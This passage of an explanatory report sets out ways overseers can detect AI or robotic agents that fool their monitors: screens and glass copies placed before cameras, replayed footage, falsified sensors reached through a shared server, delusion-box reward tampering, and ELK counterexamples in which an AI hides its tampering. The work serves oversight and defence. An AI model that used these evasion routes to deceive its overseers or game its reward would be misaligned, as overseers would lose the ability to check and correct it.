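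Michael and colleagues found that even people who know about their coded light tend to leave errors when they try to imitate it. But they tested only a limited set of strategies, and they found that an edit is especially hard to detect if it changes how much light a surface seems to reflect but not the surface's shape. Their code also has a disadvantage for live checks. It changes gradually, no faster than 9 Hz, so an agent might predict its next few milliseconds from its recent values, which it couldn't do with sudden random changes.

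### Hiding the challenge from an agent in the room

An agent that works in the room can probably see its lighting, and a camera can detect lighting changes too faint for people to notice. If each pixel has independent noise of two brightness levels, averaging a million pixels reduces the noise to 0.002 levels. Michael and colleagues use this kind of averaging to match their code even when it changes the average pixel by less than one level. An agent could measure the lamp the same way without knowing the code.

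Overseers could send the challenge in infrared light that their camera records and the agent's cameras block. This keeps the challenge secret only if the agent cannot read the overseers' feed, and an agent that can replace the feed may well be able to read it too. Random changes in zoom or exposure have the same problem. Random movements of the robot are also hard to hide, because the agent may detect them through its joint sensors.

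The most reliable protection is to separate the feed from the agent. The overseers' camera should have its own cable, computer and power supply, with no connection to any system that the agent can use. The agent then cannot insert old footage between the camera and the overseers, however well it understands the random-light test. Overseers should still run the test in case the separation fails or the agent puts a screen in front of the lens.

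Where full separation is impractical, overseers can give the agent less time to use what it senses of the challenge. They can draw the random bits at the last moment, on a computer that the agent cannot reach, and keep the deadline close to the camera's normal delay. They can also slightly delay the agent's own sensor readings, if the task permits. If the agent's cameras run 100 milliseconds behind and it has no other way to sense the lamp, it can meet an 80-millisecond deadline only by guessing. A slow assembly task might tolerate that delay better than a task that involves catching a moving object.

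A staged scene would still pass the random-light test, since a replica on the pedestal reflects the same lamps.

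## Staged scenes in front of an untouched camera

A *staged scene* is a false scene in front of a camera that works correctly. The lens is clear, the file is unaltered and the clock is right, but what the camera films is misleading. Suppose an agent has failed to guard the diamond in the vault. It could hide the failure in three ways:

- Put a screen that shows a diamond in front of the lens.
- Put a glass copy on the pedestal.
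- Hide the decisive part of the scene, for example by closing the lid of a case that should have the diamond inside.

The closed case is the easiest to handle, because overseers can refuse to give credit for a diamond they cannot see. The screen and the copy are harder to catch because the camera seems to have a clear view.

### Authentic records and true records

Footage can be authentic without being true. *Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance* (Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues, 2014), a paper for nuclear inspectors, calls footage authentic if it comes from the expected source, at the expected time, and without modification. Footage is true if the events it appears to show took place. An unaltered live recording of a glass diamond is authentic, but it is not a true record of a diamond.

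Cryptographic signing establishes authenticity in three steps:

1. The camera calculates a *hash* of the file, a short number that changes if any part of the file changes.
2. It combines the hash with a secret key to produce a signature.
3. The overseers calculate the hash again and use a matching public key to check the signature.

A valid signature shows which key signed the file and that the file has not changed since. It identifies the camera only if the secret key has never left the camera, and it shows the time only if the signed data include a timestamp from a clock the agent cannot set. Checking the signature uses only the file, so an image of a glass diamond passes as easily as an image of a real one.

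The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for signing media. Its *Content Credential* is a signed set of statements about where a file came from and how people or software have edited it. Software checks that the credential matches the file and that the signer is on a trusted list. C2PA warns in its explainer that "provenance information alone cannot tell you whether the digital content is true".

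Under the standard, credentials are optional and removable, so a missing one proves little about a picture found online. A laboratory, however, can require one on every file and treat its absence as a warning sign. The standard also lets devices other than cameras sign files. If someone crops a picture with software that doesn't update the credential, the next program to sign the file implicitly certifies the crop. Overseers should therefore accept only files signed with the camera's own key, because an agent with access to signing software might otherwise get a valid credential for altered footage.

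The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) combines signing with physical seals to check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It has reported using more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals. Its newer cameras keep the sensor chip, the critical electronics and the secret keys inside a core that detects tampering, so an intruder has little opportunity to insert false frames between the chip and the signature. Each seal has a unique identity, and inspectors either examine it on site or send it to headquarters.

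Baldwin and colleagues point out that signing a camera's images does not detect tampering "before the lens", such as placing a photograph of the scene in front of the camera. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) lists a laser range finder, then under development, that would attach to cameras to counter this.

The table shows where each protection helps.

| Point of attack | Signing at the camera | Seals | Forensic analysis |
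|---|---|---|---|
| Screen in front of the lens | No | No | Sometimes, from traces of the screen |
| Glass copy on the pedestal | No | Only a seal on the diamond's case | No |
| Decisive part hidden | No | Only a seal on the diamond's case | No, but a visibility check reveals the gap |
| Lens covered, blurred or moved | No | A sealed mount can reveal movement | Often, by comparison with a normal view |
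| Sensor chip and electronics | No, the camera signs whatever the chip supplies | Yes | Sometimes, from the noise |
| Frames changed after signing | Yes | Not needed | Sometimes |
| Old signed footage sent again | Yes, if the signature covers the time | No | Yes, with a freshness signal |

A seal on the diamond's case protects the diamond itself rather than the camera's picture of it, so it works when the task is to guard the diamond. It doesn't work when the task requires the robot to handle the object.

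### Detecting a screen

People are poor at telling a photograph of a good screen from a photograph of a real scene. In *Scoop* (Liu, Farrukh and colleagues, 2025), 43 adults viewed eight original photographs and eight photographs of large televisions displaying a scene. They knew that some of the pictures showed screens, but they were right only 50.15% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

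Software can look for several traces:

- *Moiré* is a pattern of false bands that appears when the screen's grid of pixels nearly lines up with the camera's. If neighboring screen pixels land 1.05 camera pixels apart, the grids fall back into step every 21 camera pixels, and bands can appear at that spacing.
- *Flicker* from the screen's refresh can leave bands, much as mains lighting does.
- *Reflections and uneven light* can reveal the screen's surface or its backlight.
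- *Soft edges and shifted colors* can appear because the content has passed through both a display and a second camera.
- *Missing depth* gives a screen away if the overseers can measure distance, because everything on it lies on one flat surface.

Detectors that learn the visual traces from examples can do very well on familiar material. The detector in *Mitigating S-RAHA* (Sood, Natgunanathan and colleagues, 2026) correctly classified 98.89% of 450 test images from its own collection, though it missed some pictures of high-end OLED screens. Sood and colleagues warn that high-resolution displays leave weaker traces and that detectors often struggle with unfamiliar material.

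A small test in *Receipt Replay OOD* (Vinogradov, 2026) shows how large the drop can be. Vinogradov trained three neural networks to tell photographs of identity documents from photographs of screens showing them. He then tested the networks on shop receipts, using 497 genuine pictures and 804 pictures of screens. The figures are AUROCs averaged over three training runs.

| Network | Familiar documents | Unseen receipts |
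|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Pretrained on general photographs, then adjusted | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| General image model kept fixed, with only a final classifier trained | 0.87 | 0.82 |

The network with the best score on familiar documents did slightly worse than guessing on the receipts. It had probably learned features of the training pictures that had little to do with screens. The general image model did much better on the receipts, so overseers who want a detector of this type should probably start from such a model. The objects and the recording equipment both changed between the two tests, so the results do not show how much of the drop came from the unfamiliar screens.

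Filming a screen also interferes with detectors for generated video. *Through the Lens* (2025) tested deepfake detectors on videos filmed from several screens. Accuracy fell most on two screens with low pixel density, which also produced the strongest moiré. Overseers should therefore check for signs of a screen first and, if they find any, distrust a deepfake detector's classification of the footage as real.

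### Measuring depth

Depth is a more general clue because it doesn't depend on the type of screen. A depth sensor measures the distance to each part of the scene by sending out light and timing its return. A screen is flat, but so are walls, floors and tabletops, so flatness alone is not suspicious.

Scoop, the system that Liu and colleagues built, solves this by comparing two depth maps, one from the depth sensor and one from a neural network that estimates depth from the color picture alone, much as a person would. For a plain wall, both maps are flat. For a television showing a vault, the sensor's map is flat, but the network's map shows a pedestal several meters in front of a wall. Scoop divides the scene into regions, compares the maps in each one, and highlights the regions where they differ.

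Liu and colleagues tested Scoop on 44 ordinary scenes and 78 scenes staged with televisions, a projector and cardboard cutouts. It caught 94.81% of the staged scenes with an iPhone's depth sensor and 74.03% with a Samsung phone's. The Samsung version had a false alarm rate of 17.78%. The paper reports 0.02% for the iPhone version, which is hard to reconcile with 44 ordinary scenes, since a single false alarm would be 2.3%. The iPhone version also wrongly flagged one of the eight original photographs from the study with human participants (12.5%).

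Reducing the detail in the iPhone's depth maps lowered recall only to 90.91%, but it raised the false alarm rate to 17.78%. A laboratory can choose a good sensor and tune the system to one room, which should reduce false alarms. The analysis was slow, taking 69 seconds on average for a detailed iPhone picture, but a laboratory could check selected frames after a run.

Scoop can't reliably detect a picture of something that is itself flat. A signed contract has no depth, so the depth sensor can't distinguish it from a picture of it, and the same would apply to a printed label or the face of a gauge. If a robot's task is to bring a gauge to a certain reading, a photograph of the gauge showing that reading could pass. The phones' sensors also reached only about eight meters. Ishizue, Rampazzi and Sugawara (2026) showed that an attacker can defeat checks that use infrared depth sensors by presenting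 different views to the color camera and the sensor, and they proposed a defense built into the sensor.

Overseers without a depth sensor can use *parallax*, the way near objects shift more than distant ones when a camera moves sideways. The shift in pixels is

shift = f × b / Z

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels, b is the distance the camera moves, and Z is the distance to the object. If f is 1,000 and the camera moves 0.1 meters, a diamond 2 meters away shifts by 50 pixels and a wall 4 meters away shifts by 25. On a screen that faces the camera from 1 meter away, the diamond and the wall both shift by 100.

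The overseers should control this movement and make it unpredictable, because otherwise a screen could change its picture to match. A random-light test should also expose a screen. Baldwin and colleagues built a version that projects colored spots onto the scene. Their mock-up projected a visible blue spot onto a toolbox in a bright room, but they had not yet automated the search for spots.

### Detecting a physical copy

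A glass diamond has real depth, shifts correctly when the camera moves, and reflects the overseers' lamps. It has no pixels, refresh rate or backlight. Scoop would fail against an accurate glass copy, because the measured and estimated depths would agree. The overseers have to measure a property that differs between the real diamond and the copy.

One option is to put a scale under the pedestal. Diamond has a density of about 3.5 grams per cubic centimeter and ordinary glass about 2.5, so a glass copy of a 2-gram diamond would weigh about 1.4 grams. The scale would detect the difference unless the agent added 0.6 grams of something else. Thermal conductivity is harder to imitate because diamond conducts heat roughly a thousand times better than glass. A warm probe touching the stone would cool much faster against diamond than against glass.

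Nuclear inspectors face the same problem with used reactor fuel. It sits under several meters of water in storage pools, where a dummy can look like real fuel to the naked eye. The IAEA handbook describes a viewing device that filters out most visible light and shows the ultraviolet glow produced by the fuel's radiation in water. An inspector looks straight down at each item and says aloud whether it is fuel, while a colleague compares the answers with the operator's records.

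The glow can be too faint to see after long storage, or the water can be too cloudy, so inspectors also lower radiation detectors into the pool. Metal parts from a reactor can become radioactive too, so the detectors look for gamma rays from particular substances. Cesium-137, for example, forms when fuel undergoes fission, while cobalt-60 indicates metal that has been exposed to neutrons. A measurement is most useful when a fake can pass it only by having the property that makes the original valuable.

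For many robot tasks, that property is mechanical. A plug resting against a socket may look connected, but it will come away when someone pulls it. A glued part should hold a certain load, and a pump should move water. Overseers can test these properties after the robot finishes, with a tool the robot doesn't control.

Hidden details can also reveal a copy. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* describes a diamond with a tiny flaw that a thief doesn't know about. If the thief replaced the diamond with a picture or a copy, the substitute would lack the flaw, and overseers could notice the change by comparing new footage with old. The method needs at least one genuine picture from before the substitution. It also fails against a thief who knows the diamond perfectly, and a robot that handles an object every day may come to know it very well.

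### Filming the substitution

An agent that stages a scene usually has to do so in front of the camera it is trying to fool. Because that camera still works, it may record the robot carrying in a screen or swapping the diamond. Earlier footage can therefore reveal the staging even when the final image looks perfect.

To use this evidence, overseers need to know that the scene was real at the start and then keep it in view. They can inspect the diamond by hand before switching the agent on, and begin recording before they leave the room. If the view stays clear until the end, any substitution must appear in the footage.

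The frame rate also has to be high enough to capture the movement. IAEA cameras take still pictures at intervals chosen to record at least two images of any item while someone moves it. If the fastest possible removal takes T seconds, the interval should be no longer than T/2. Ordinary video at 30 frames per second easily meets this condition for a robot arm that takes half a second to move an item, since it records about 15 frames of the movement. But a reviewer or software still has to examine those frames, and they don't help a judge who sees only the last picture of a run.

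Camera surveillance sometimes fails anyway. For dry storage casks, the IAEA keeps a baseline profile of the radiation along each cask's length. After a gap in surveillance, inspectors compare a new measurement with the baseline. Overseers of a vault could do the same with the diamond's weight and thermal properties, which would let them resume monitoring without assuming that nothing happened during the gap.

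### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, described the extreme case of staging in 2011. They imagine a *delusion box*, which lets an agent change everything it observes. At step t, the agent receives

o(t) = d(o′(t))

where o′(t) is what the world would have shown it and d is a program that the agent chooses as part of its action. At first, d leaves the observation unchanged. Ring and Orseau then ask what four idealized agents would do with the box.

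| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Reward, which arrives as part of its observations | Sets the reward to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as reaching a goal | Produces those observations directly |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Makes its observations easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Learning about its environment | Avoids relying on the box, which would teach it little |

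For the reinforcement learner, they also work out how sure it must be that the box exists. Let rewards range from 0 to 1, let P be the probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward the agent can expect without using it. Using the box is worth at least P × 1. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1, which generously assumes full reward if there is no box. The first value is larger when

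P > 1 / (2 − r)

If honest work earns an average reward of 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. If the average is 0.9, it will do so by the time it is about 91% sure. An agent that is good at its task needs more certainty, but it still ends up using the box because honest work can't earn more than the guaranteed maximum.

The box changes what the agent observes, whereas a staged scene changes what the overseers see. The two are closely related if the overseers' judgment determines the reward. The reinforcement learner has to falsify only its reward, so it can still see the rest of the world accurately.

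No detector can work if the agent completely controls what overseers observe. Suppose the agent can produce the same range of observations whether or not the diamond is there. A detector that uses only those observations will flag both cases equally often, so its recall equals its false alarm rate and its AUROC is 0.5. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* reaches a similar conclusion about a vault whose sensors have shown a perfect simulation from the beginning.

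Real robots have much less control than Ring and Orseau's agents, which have unlimited computing power and have already explored enough to learn about the box. Those agents can rewrite any observation instantly and without effort, and the rest of the world cannot inspect the program they use. A robot has to find or make its props and move them into place, in a room where other instruments may be running. It can rarely match an object's weight, heat and appearance all at once. Overseers also have evidence from before the robot arrived.

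Changing what an agent values might remove its motive to stage scenes. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues for agents that value the state of the world in their internal model instead of their observations. Such an agent would gain nothing from a false picture of a diamond if its model represented the diamond as gone. But the model has to be accurate, and overseers would still need a way to check that training had produced such an agent.

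### Staging by learned agents

A robot can stage a scene without access to any software. The learned claw made an empty grip look like a grasp using only its ordinary movements. Separating the camera's feed from the agent is a strong defense against replay, but it doesn't prevent staging, and neither do most tests of the file.

An accidental tamperer is more likely to find a position that looks finished, such as a peg balanced on the rim of its hole, than to make a fake such as a glass diamond. It would then repeat that position because the judge approves. Recapture detectors would not catch this, but pulling on the peg would. A tamperer that plans could deliberately use whatever is in the room. Overseers can limit its options by removing screens, mirrors and spare parts, and by counting the remaining objects before and after each run.

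People staged the scenes in all the recapture tests described above, so the recall figures may not apply to scenes staged by learned agents. For screens, depth measurement is the method most likely to work against agents too, because it depends on the shape of the scene and not on who arranged it. For physical copies and unfinished work, overseers need to examine the object itself.

The IAEA works on the same principle. Its basic method is to count and measure nuclear material, and its cameras supplement those inspections. A laboratory that cannot examine the result of every run can examine a random sample. If an agent stages a share s of its runs, and a physical test always exposes the staging, the chance of finding at least one case in n inspections is approximately

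1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If 5% of runs are staged, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one staged run. The overseers should choose the sample after the runs are over, since an agent that could tell which runs they would inspect might stage only the others.

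## Cross-checking several sensors

If an agent fools some sensors but overlooks one, their readings contradict each other. For example, if it replaces the diamond on the vault's pedestal with a glass copy, the camera still shows a diamond, but a scale under the pedestal reads 1.4 grams instead of 2. SurFi applies the same principle by comparing video with Wi-Fi signals.

If overseers want only an alarm, any disagreement between sensors is enough to trigger it. If they also want to know what happened, they have to decide which sensors to believe, and two sensors are often too few for that. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that a conflict between camera and radar indicates abnormal sensing but doesn't always reveal which sensor is responsible. With three sensors, overseers can take a majority vote, though how much it helps depends on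 whether the sensors tend to fail together.

### Independent and shared failures

Suppose an agent compromises each of three cameras with probability 0.1, and a compromised camera shows a diamond that is no longer there. The majority is wrong when the agent has compromised at least two. If the cameras fail independently, the chance of that is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three cameras each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a majority vote among them is wrong 2.8% of the time. But if all three fail together from one cause, such as access to the server that stores their footage, the error stays at 10%.

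Most real systems lie between these extremes. Reliability engineers often use the beta-factor model, in which a share β of each part's failures comes from a cause that makes every part fail at once. With β = 0.1, the shared cause occurs with probability 0.01, and otherwise each camera fails independently with probability 0.09.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Majority wrong | All three wrong |
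|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| One tenth | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

The last column matters more for detection, because three false pictures that agree raise no alarm. A small shared cause hardly affects the vote, but it makes this undetected failure about ten times as likely. Adding cameras doesn't help much, because the 1% from the shared cause remains however many there are.

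Components often fail together even when nobody intends it. *Correlated Failures in Hybrid Post-Quantum and Quantum Key Distribution* (2026), which studies layered encryption, cites evidence from Knight and Leveson of high rates of common-cause failure in software. Failures caused by deliberate tampering are probably even more correlated, because the tampering all has a single motive. If a planner gains nothing by tampering with one camera out of three, it will either tamper with enough of them to benefit or leave them all alone.

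### What control theory guarantees

Control engineers have worked out exactly how many false sensors a system can tolerate. They call the problem *secure state estimation*. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, use the model

x(t+1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

The state x is a list of numbers that describe the system, such as positions or weights. A determines how the state changes at each step, C determines what each sensor measures, and y is the list of readings. The attack, e, is zero for sensors the attacker doesn't control and can take any value for the others. The attacker controls at most q of the p sensors, and always the same ones.

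The true reading cannot be recovered once the attacker controls half of the sensors. Suppose four scales weigh a pedestal that should hold a 2-gram diamond, and two read 2 grams while two read 0. The diamond may be there, with the attacker controlling the scales that read 0, or it may be gone, with the attacker controlling the other two. Both explanations fit every reading, so no calculation can determine which is true. A fifth scale that the attacker did not control would show which is correct.

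The general condition extends this to sensors that measure different things. Take any two possible states and call the difference between them z. Fawzi and colleagues prove that overseers can recover the true state from T rounds of readings if and only if, for every z other than zero,

|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CAᵀ⁻¹z)| > 2q

The left side is the number of sensors whose readings would at some point differ between the two states. If only 2q sensors differed, an attacker who controlled q sensors could make either state look like the other.

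*Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) states the condition in a form that is easier to check. A system is *observable* if its readings over time determine its state, and *s-sparse observable* if it remains observable after any s sensors are removed. Recovering the state when s sensors are false requires 2s-sparse observability. The number doubles because two possible states may each imply that a different set of s sensors is false, and only the sensors outside both sets can then be used to tell which state is correct. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) proves the same condition for a class of nonlinear systems.

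Detecting an attack takes less redundancy than recovering the true reading. *Sensor Attack Detection Method for Encrypted State Observers* (2025) uses the known result that overseers can detect an attack on up to k sensors if the system stays observable when any k sensors are removed. With five scales under one pedestal, overseers can recover the true weight if at most two scales are false, but they can detect a contradiction even if four are. Overseers who inspect the diamond after every alarm therefore need only one accurate scale.

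### A small system where the condition holds or fails

Fawzi and colleagues give an example with as many sensors as parts of the state, where the parts change places in a cycle. A turntable with three trays and a scale at each of its three positions works this way. Tray A should hold a 2-gram diamond, but the diamond is gone. Trays B and C hold 4 and 7 grams. The agent has falsified scale 1 so that it reads 2 grams when tray A is on it.

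| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale 1 (false) | A: 2 | B: 4 | C: 7 |
| Scale 2 | B: 4 | C: 7 | A: 0 |
| Scale 3 | C: 7 | A: 0 | B: 4 |

After three steps, every scale has weighed every tray. Any one scale's readings would be enough to determine the state, so the system is 2-sparse observable and tolerates one false scale. Scales 2 and 3 give the same weight for tray A, so the majority reading overrides scale 1's. If the agent had falsified two scales in the same way, the majority reading would be false, but the third scale's reading would still differ from it.

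If the turntable stops, the condition fails. Only scale 1 weighs tray A, so no other reading conflicts with the false 2 grams, and the overseers can neither recover the weight nor detect the attack. The number of scales is the same whether or not the turntable moves, so moving an object past several instruments can provide redundancy that would otherwise require more hardware, as long as nobody swaps the object between measurements.

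This kind of weakness can be hard to notice in a system with many sensors. Fawzi and colleagues also simulated a power network with 35 sensors. Their method recovered the network's state in every trial with up to four false sensors, and in more than 90% of trials with up to 12. But the attacker was not allowed to tamper with one sensor, which measured the angle of a generator's rotor. The other 34 sensors can't fully determine the network's state without it, so an attacker who could choose any sensor would need to tamper with only that one.

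### When one agent can reach every sensor

All of these guarantees assume a limit on how many sensors the attacker controls. The review *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) explains that adding sensors cannot replace this assumption, because each new sensor supplies another equation but also adds another unknown if its reading might be false. Engineers justify the assumption on the grounds that sensors are spread over a large area and attackers have limited resources.

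That assumption is reasonable for a power grid, but a single agent with access to a whole site may violate it. In a robot laboratory, the agent works among the sensors, which may share a room, a network and a power supply. Suppose five sensors measure the same thing and three of them send their data through one server. Five sensors can tolerate two false readings, but an agent that breaks into the server can falsify three. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which applies these conditions to safety monitors for learned controllers, warns that such a monitor's guarantee fails abruptly rather than gradually.

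An agent that falsifies many sensors must also make the false readings agree to pass a cross-check. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) shows that a system with less redundancy than the standard condition requires can still recover its state unless enough of the false values match. An agent that disrupts several instruments by accident will probably leave conflicting readings, but one that plans its tampering can coordinate them. Some tricks need no coordination, such as replacing a diamond with a glass copy that every camera in the room will see.

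Overseers should count the separate ways an agent could reach their sensors, not just the sensors themselves. If ten cameras share one network switch, they offer little more protection than one camera against an agent that can reach the switch. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about cars. Its cross-check depends on an attacker being unable to falsify both the radio messages a car receives and the sensors that would contradict them. The paper recommends either hardware that authenticates each sensor's output or sensors that an attacker would have to reach in different ways.

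### Tests on drones and vehicles

A cross-check can look strong but miss an error that all the sensors share, as can happen in drone swarms. Each drone gets its position from satellite signals, which an attacker can imitate. A common defense compares the positions the drones report with the distances they measure between each other by radio. If two drones report that they are at 10 and 15 meters along a line, the radio should show 5 meters between them. But if false signals move both reports by 3 meters, to 13 and 18, the reported positions are still 5 meters apart, so the check misses the error.

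Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, simulated a slow shift of this kind. One published defense flagged 1 of 60 attacks (1.7%), below the 5% false alarm rate it was set to allow. Two checks based only on relative positions had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.56 across different speeds.

Park and Yoo then gave half of the drones an independent estimate of their position, such as one from a camera that recognizes landmarks. The AUROC rose to 1.0 for shifts of 5 and 20 centimeters per second, and to 0.73 for a shift of 2 centimeters per second. Like the original check, however, this one was vulnerable to shared failures, and a 10% rate of them among the independent references reduced detection from 100% to 17%. The results also reflected the limit of one half, as the swarm recovered its positions with an error of 0.31 meters when a quarter of the references were false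 and 2.27 meters when half were.

The same researchers later found evidence of the shift in more basic data. In *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026), they examine the signals from which each drone calculates its position. A signal from a satellite reaches the swarm as an almost flat wave, but one from a nearby transmitter is curved. At a distance q from the center of the swarm, the curve delays the signal by a length of about

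q² / (2d)

where d is the distance to the transmitter. For q = 45 meters and d = 5 kilometers, this is 20 centimeters. For a real satellite it is less than a millimeter. The attacker can delay the whole signal but cannot flatten the curve.

In simulations with 16 drones, this test detected the attack in 13% to 60% of ten-second windows in straight flight, and in every window when the swarm turned and the drones had precise receivers. An earlier check on positions detected it in at most 5% of windows. Overseers of a robot should likewise keep the raw readings from each sensor, because a summary such as "object in place" can discard the detail that would have revealed the tampering.

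Sensors of different kinds share fewer weaknesses. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes mirrors that cause a vehicle's lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to report objects that aren't there. A thermal camera exposed the false objects in both scenarios tested, because it recorded only the background temperature where they should have been. However, Khan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, inserted matching false objects into camera and lidar data and found that such agreement can mislead a driving system that combines the two.

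### Honest sensors also disagree

A cross-check can be useless if the sensors often disagree even when nobody has tampered with them. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) ran one detector on camera images and another on lidar data from ordinary driving, then checked which of 187,544 real objects each detector found.

| Objects | Camera only | Lidar only | Total disagreement |
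|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8.6% | 22.4% | 31.0% |
| Cars | 5.3% | 19.6% | 24.9% |
| Trucks | 2.9% | 24.2% | 27.1% |
| Traffic cones | 16.8% | 14.3% | 31.1% |
| Anything within 10 meters | 10.4% | 13.5% | 23.9% |

Nobody had tampered with this data. If overseers treated every disagreement as an alarm, and tampering affected 1% of objects, only about 3% of alarms would be real, even if every case of tampering raised an alarm.

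Disagreement between sensors is partly predictable. It is far more common for only the cameras to detect a small object, such as a cone, than for only the cameras to detect a truck. *Seeing is Deceiving* also warns that in low light a camera will naturally miss obstacles that lidar can detect. Overseers can therefore measure how much their own sensors normally disagree about each object in the trusted set, and raise an alarm only when the gap is unusual. The thresholds may have to differ between devices. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026) reports that phone models with different motion sensors will probably need different thresholds to keep false alarms low in checks on satellite positions.

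More sensors also create more chances for a false alarm. Five sensors form 10 pairs and ten sensors form 45. If each pair gives a false alarm in 1% of runs, independently of the others, there will be at least one false alarm in about 10% of runs with five sensors and 36% with ten. Overseers who add sensors therefore need a stricter threshold for each pair, or a single score for all the readings together.

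### Christiano's counterexamples

Paul Christiano considers what happens if the agent tampers with too many sensors for the control theorists' methods to work. In the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, he describes a case where each of four strategies that other researchers had suggested for the vault would fail.

The strategies are meant to help train a *reporter*, a model that answers questions about what the vault's AI knows, such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases where they think they know the answer. They want it to describe the vault, but it could do just as well in training by predicting what a person would conclude from the sensors. Such a reporter would call the diamond safe whenever the sensors made it look safe.

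One proposal is to install **held-out sensors**, a second set that the AI is never asked to predict, and to show their readings to the people who answer the training questions. Tampering that fools the first set may sometimes be visible in the second. The proposal fails if the reporter learns to predict both sets and works out what a person would conclude from all the readings. This may not be much harder than predicting one set. The AI might notice the extra sensors, or infer where they are from what it knows of the overseers' habits. If it is unsure whether a sensor exists, it can assume that it does.

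In *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, John Wentworth suggests that overseers compare the predicted readings of held-out sensors with those of the sensors that determine the plan's score, since a planner gains nothing by falsifying the held-out ones. Overseers would not use the held-out sensors to train a reporter.

A trick aimed at the scored sensors can still fool the held-out ones by accident. Commenters on the post give the example of a screen placed far from two neighboring cameras, which appears in both pictures even if only one camera affects the score. Adding scored cameras makes this worse, because with a grid of them the easiest trick may be a counterfeit diamond that looks right from every angle. Held-out sensors of a different kind, such as a scale when all the scored sensors are cameras, avoid much of this problem.

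The check also loses value as overseers discard systems that fail it and build new ones. Suppose overseers expect 60% of the systems they might build to fool only the scored sensors, 10% to fool both sets, and 30% to be honest. A system that passes the check then has a 30 / 40 = 75% chance of being honest. After building many systems that fail, the overseers should conclude that tampering is more common than they thought. If the true figures are 84%, 14% and 2%, a system that passes has only a 2 / 16 = 12.5% chance of being honest.

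One proposal is to install sensors at random places and train a model to predict a sensor's reading from its description. People could then use the model to predict the readings of many hypothetical sensors. The hope is that one of these predicted views, perhaps from behind the pedestal, would reveal the tampering.

One difficulty is that every sensor in the training data existed, so the model has never learned what to predict for a sensor it can identify as imaginary. It may treat the description as a sign that something odd is happening. The other difficulty remains even if the model answers as intended. If the AI finds and falsifies every sensor in the vault, it would have falsified the imaginary one too, so the correct prediction is a picture of a diamond. In the extreme case, tiny machines replace everything in the room with fakes that respond realistically to any test, and no sensor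 would help.

Overseers could instead wait until the run ends, then ask another AI to design an experiment that would prove them wrong. For example, it might guide them through building an X-ray machine that shows that the room is empty. This approach relies on what actually happened having left some trace that a good enough experiment could find.

An experiment to check the sensors fails if the AI has also compromised the instruments that record it or the machinery that carries it out. Overseers could try to use the instruments that the AI itself depends on, because it would harm itself by corrupting them. But the AI may have built other tools by then, or it may hide the information it needs inside pictures that look harmless to people.

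The helper AI may also manufacture evidence. If it can tamper with an honest vault and then reveal its own tampering, it can produce alarming results for any vault, so those results don't show whether the vault had already been tampered with. One possible solution is for overseers to distrust a vault only when an experiment with few steps produces alarming results, because revealing existing tampering should take fewer steps than tampering and then revealing it.

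Christiano answers with an example in which an AI tampers for 10N + 100 steps to create a deception that takes N steps to undo. The shortest tampering, with N near zero, takes about 100 steps, so creating false evidence in an untampered vault also takes roughly 100 steps.

| N | Steps spent tampering | Steps to undo it | Compared with about 100 steps from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 10 | Much shorter, so the vault looks suspicious |
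| 50 | 600 | 50 | Shorter |
| 100 | 1,100 | 100 | About equal |
| 150 | 1,600 | 150 | Longer, so the vault looks safer than an honest one |

By Christiano's formula, undoing tampering takes longer than tampering from scratch only once N passes about 100. At N = 100, which he uses as an example of undoing taking longer, the two are about equal. His point still holds, because an AI that tampers for long enough can make its vault look safer than an untouched one. Limiting the length of a run may be a defense. If a run lasts only 1,000 steps, N cannot exceed 90, so counting steps still works.

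The last proposal is to look for plans that resemble the AI's plan but lead to tampering that people can see. For example, someone who puts a false picture in front of a camera has to choose what it shows. A nearly identical plan could use a picture of something impossible, and people would recognize the tampering even if they didn't understand how it worked.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates the idea with a thief who puts a screen in front of the camera in 1 second, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on. The tenth attempt takes about 2 milliseconds and fits between two frames. A person watching the video would notice the first nine attempts and miss the tenth, although the tenth is almost the same as the ninth.

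Christiano objects that some plans may be brittle, so that any small change leads to no tampering at all. His extreme example is an AI that commits to its next 50,000 actions and installs a device that cuts its power if it departs from them. Changing one action then stops the AI instead of exposing its tampering. More realistically, a small change at step 17 might alter what is possible at step 140. Two plans could be alike in a way that matters to the AI but look completely different to a person.

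### How much cheap sensors still help

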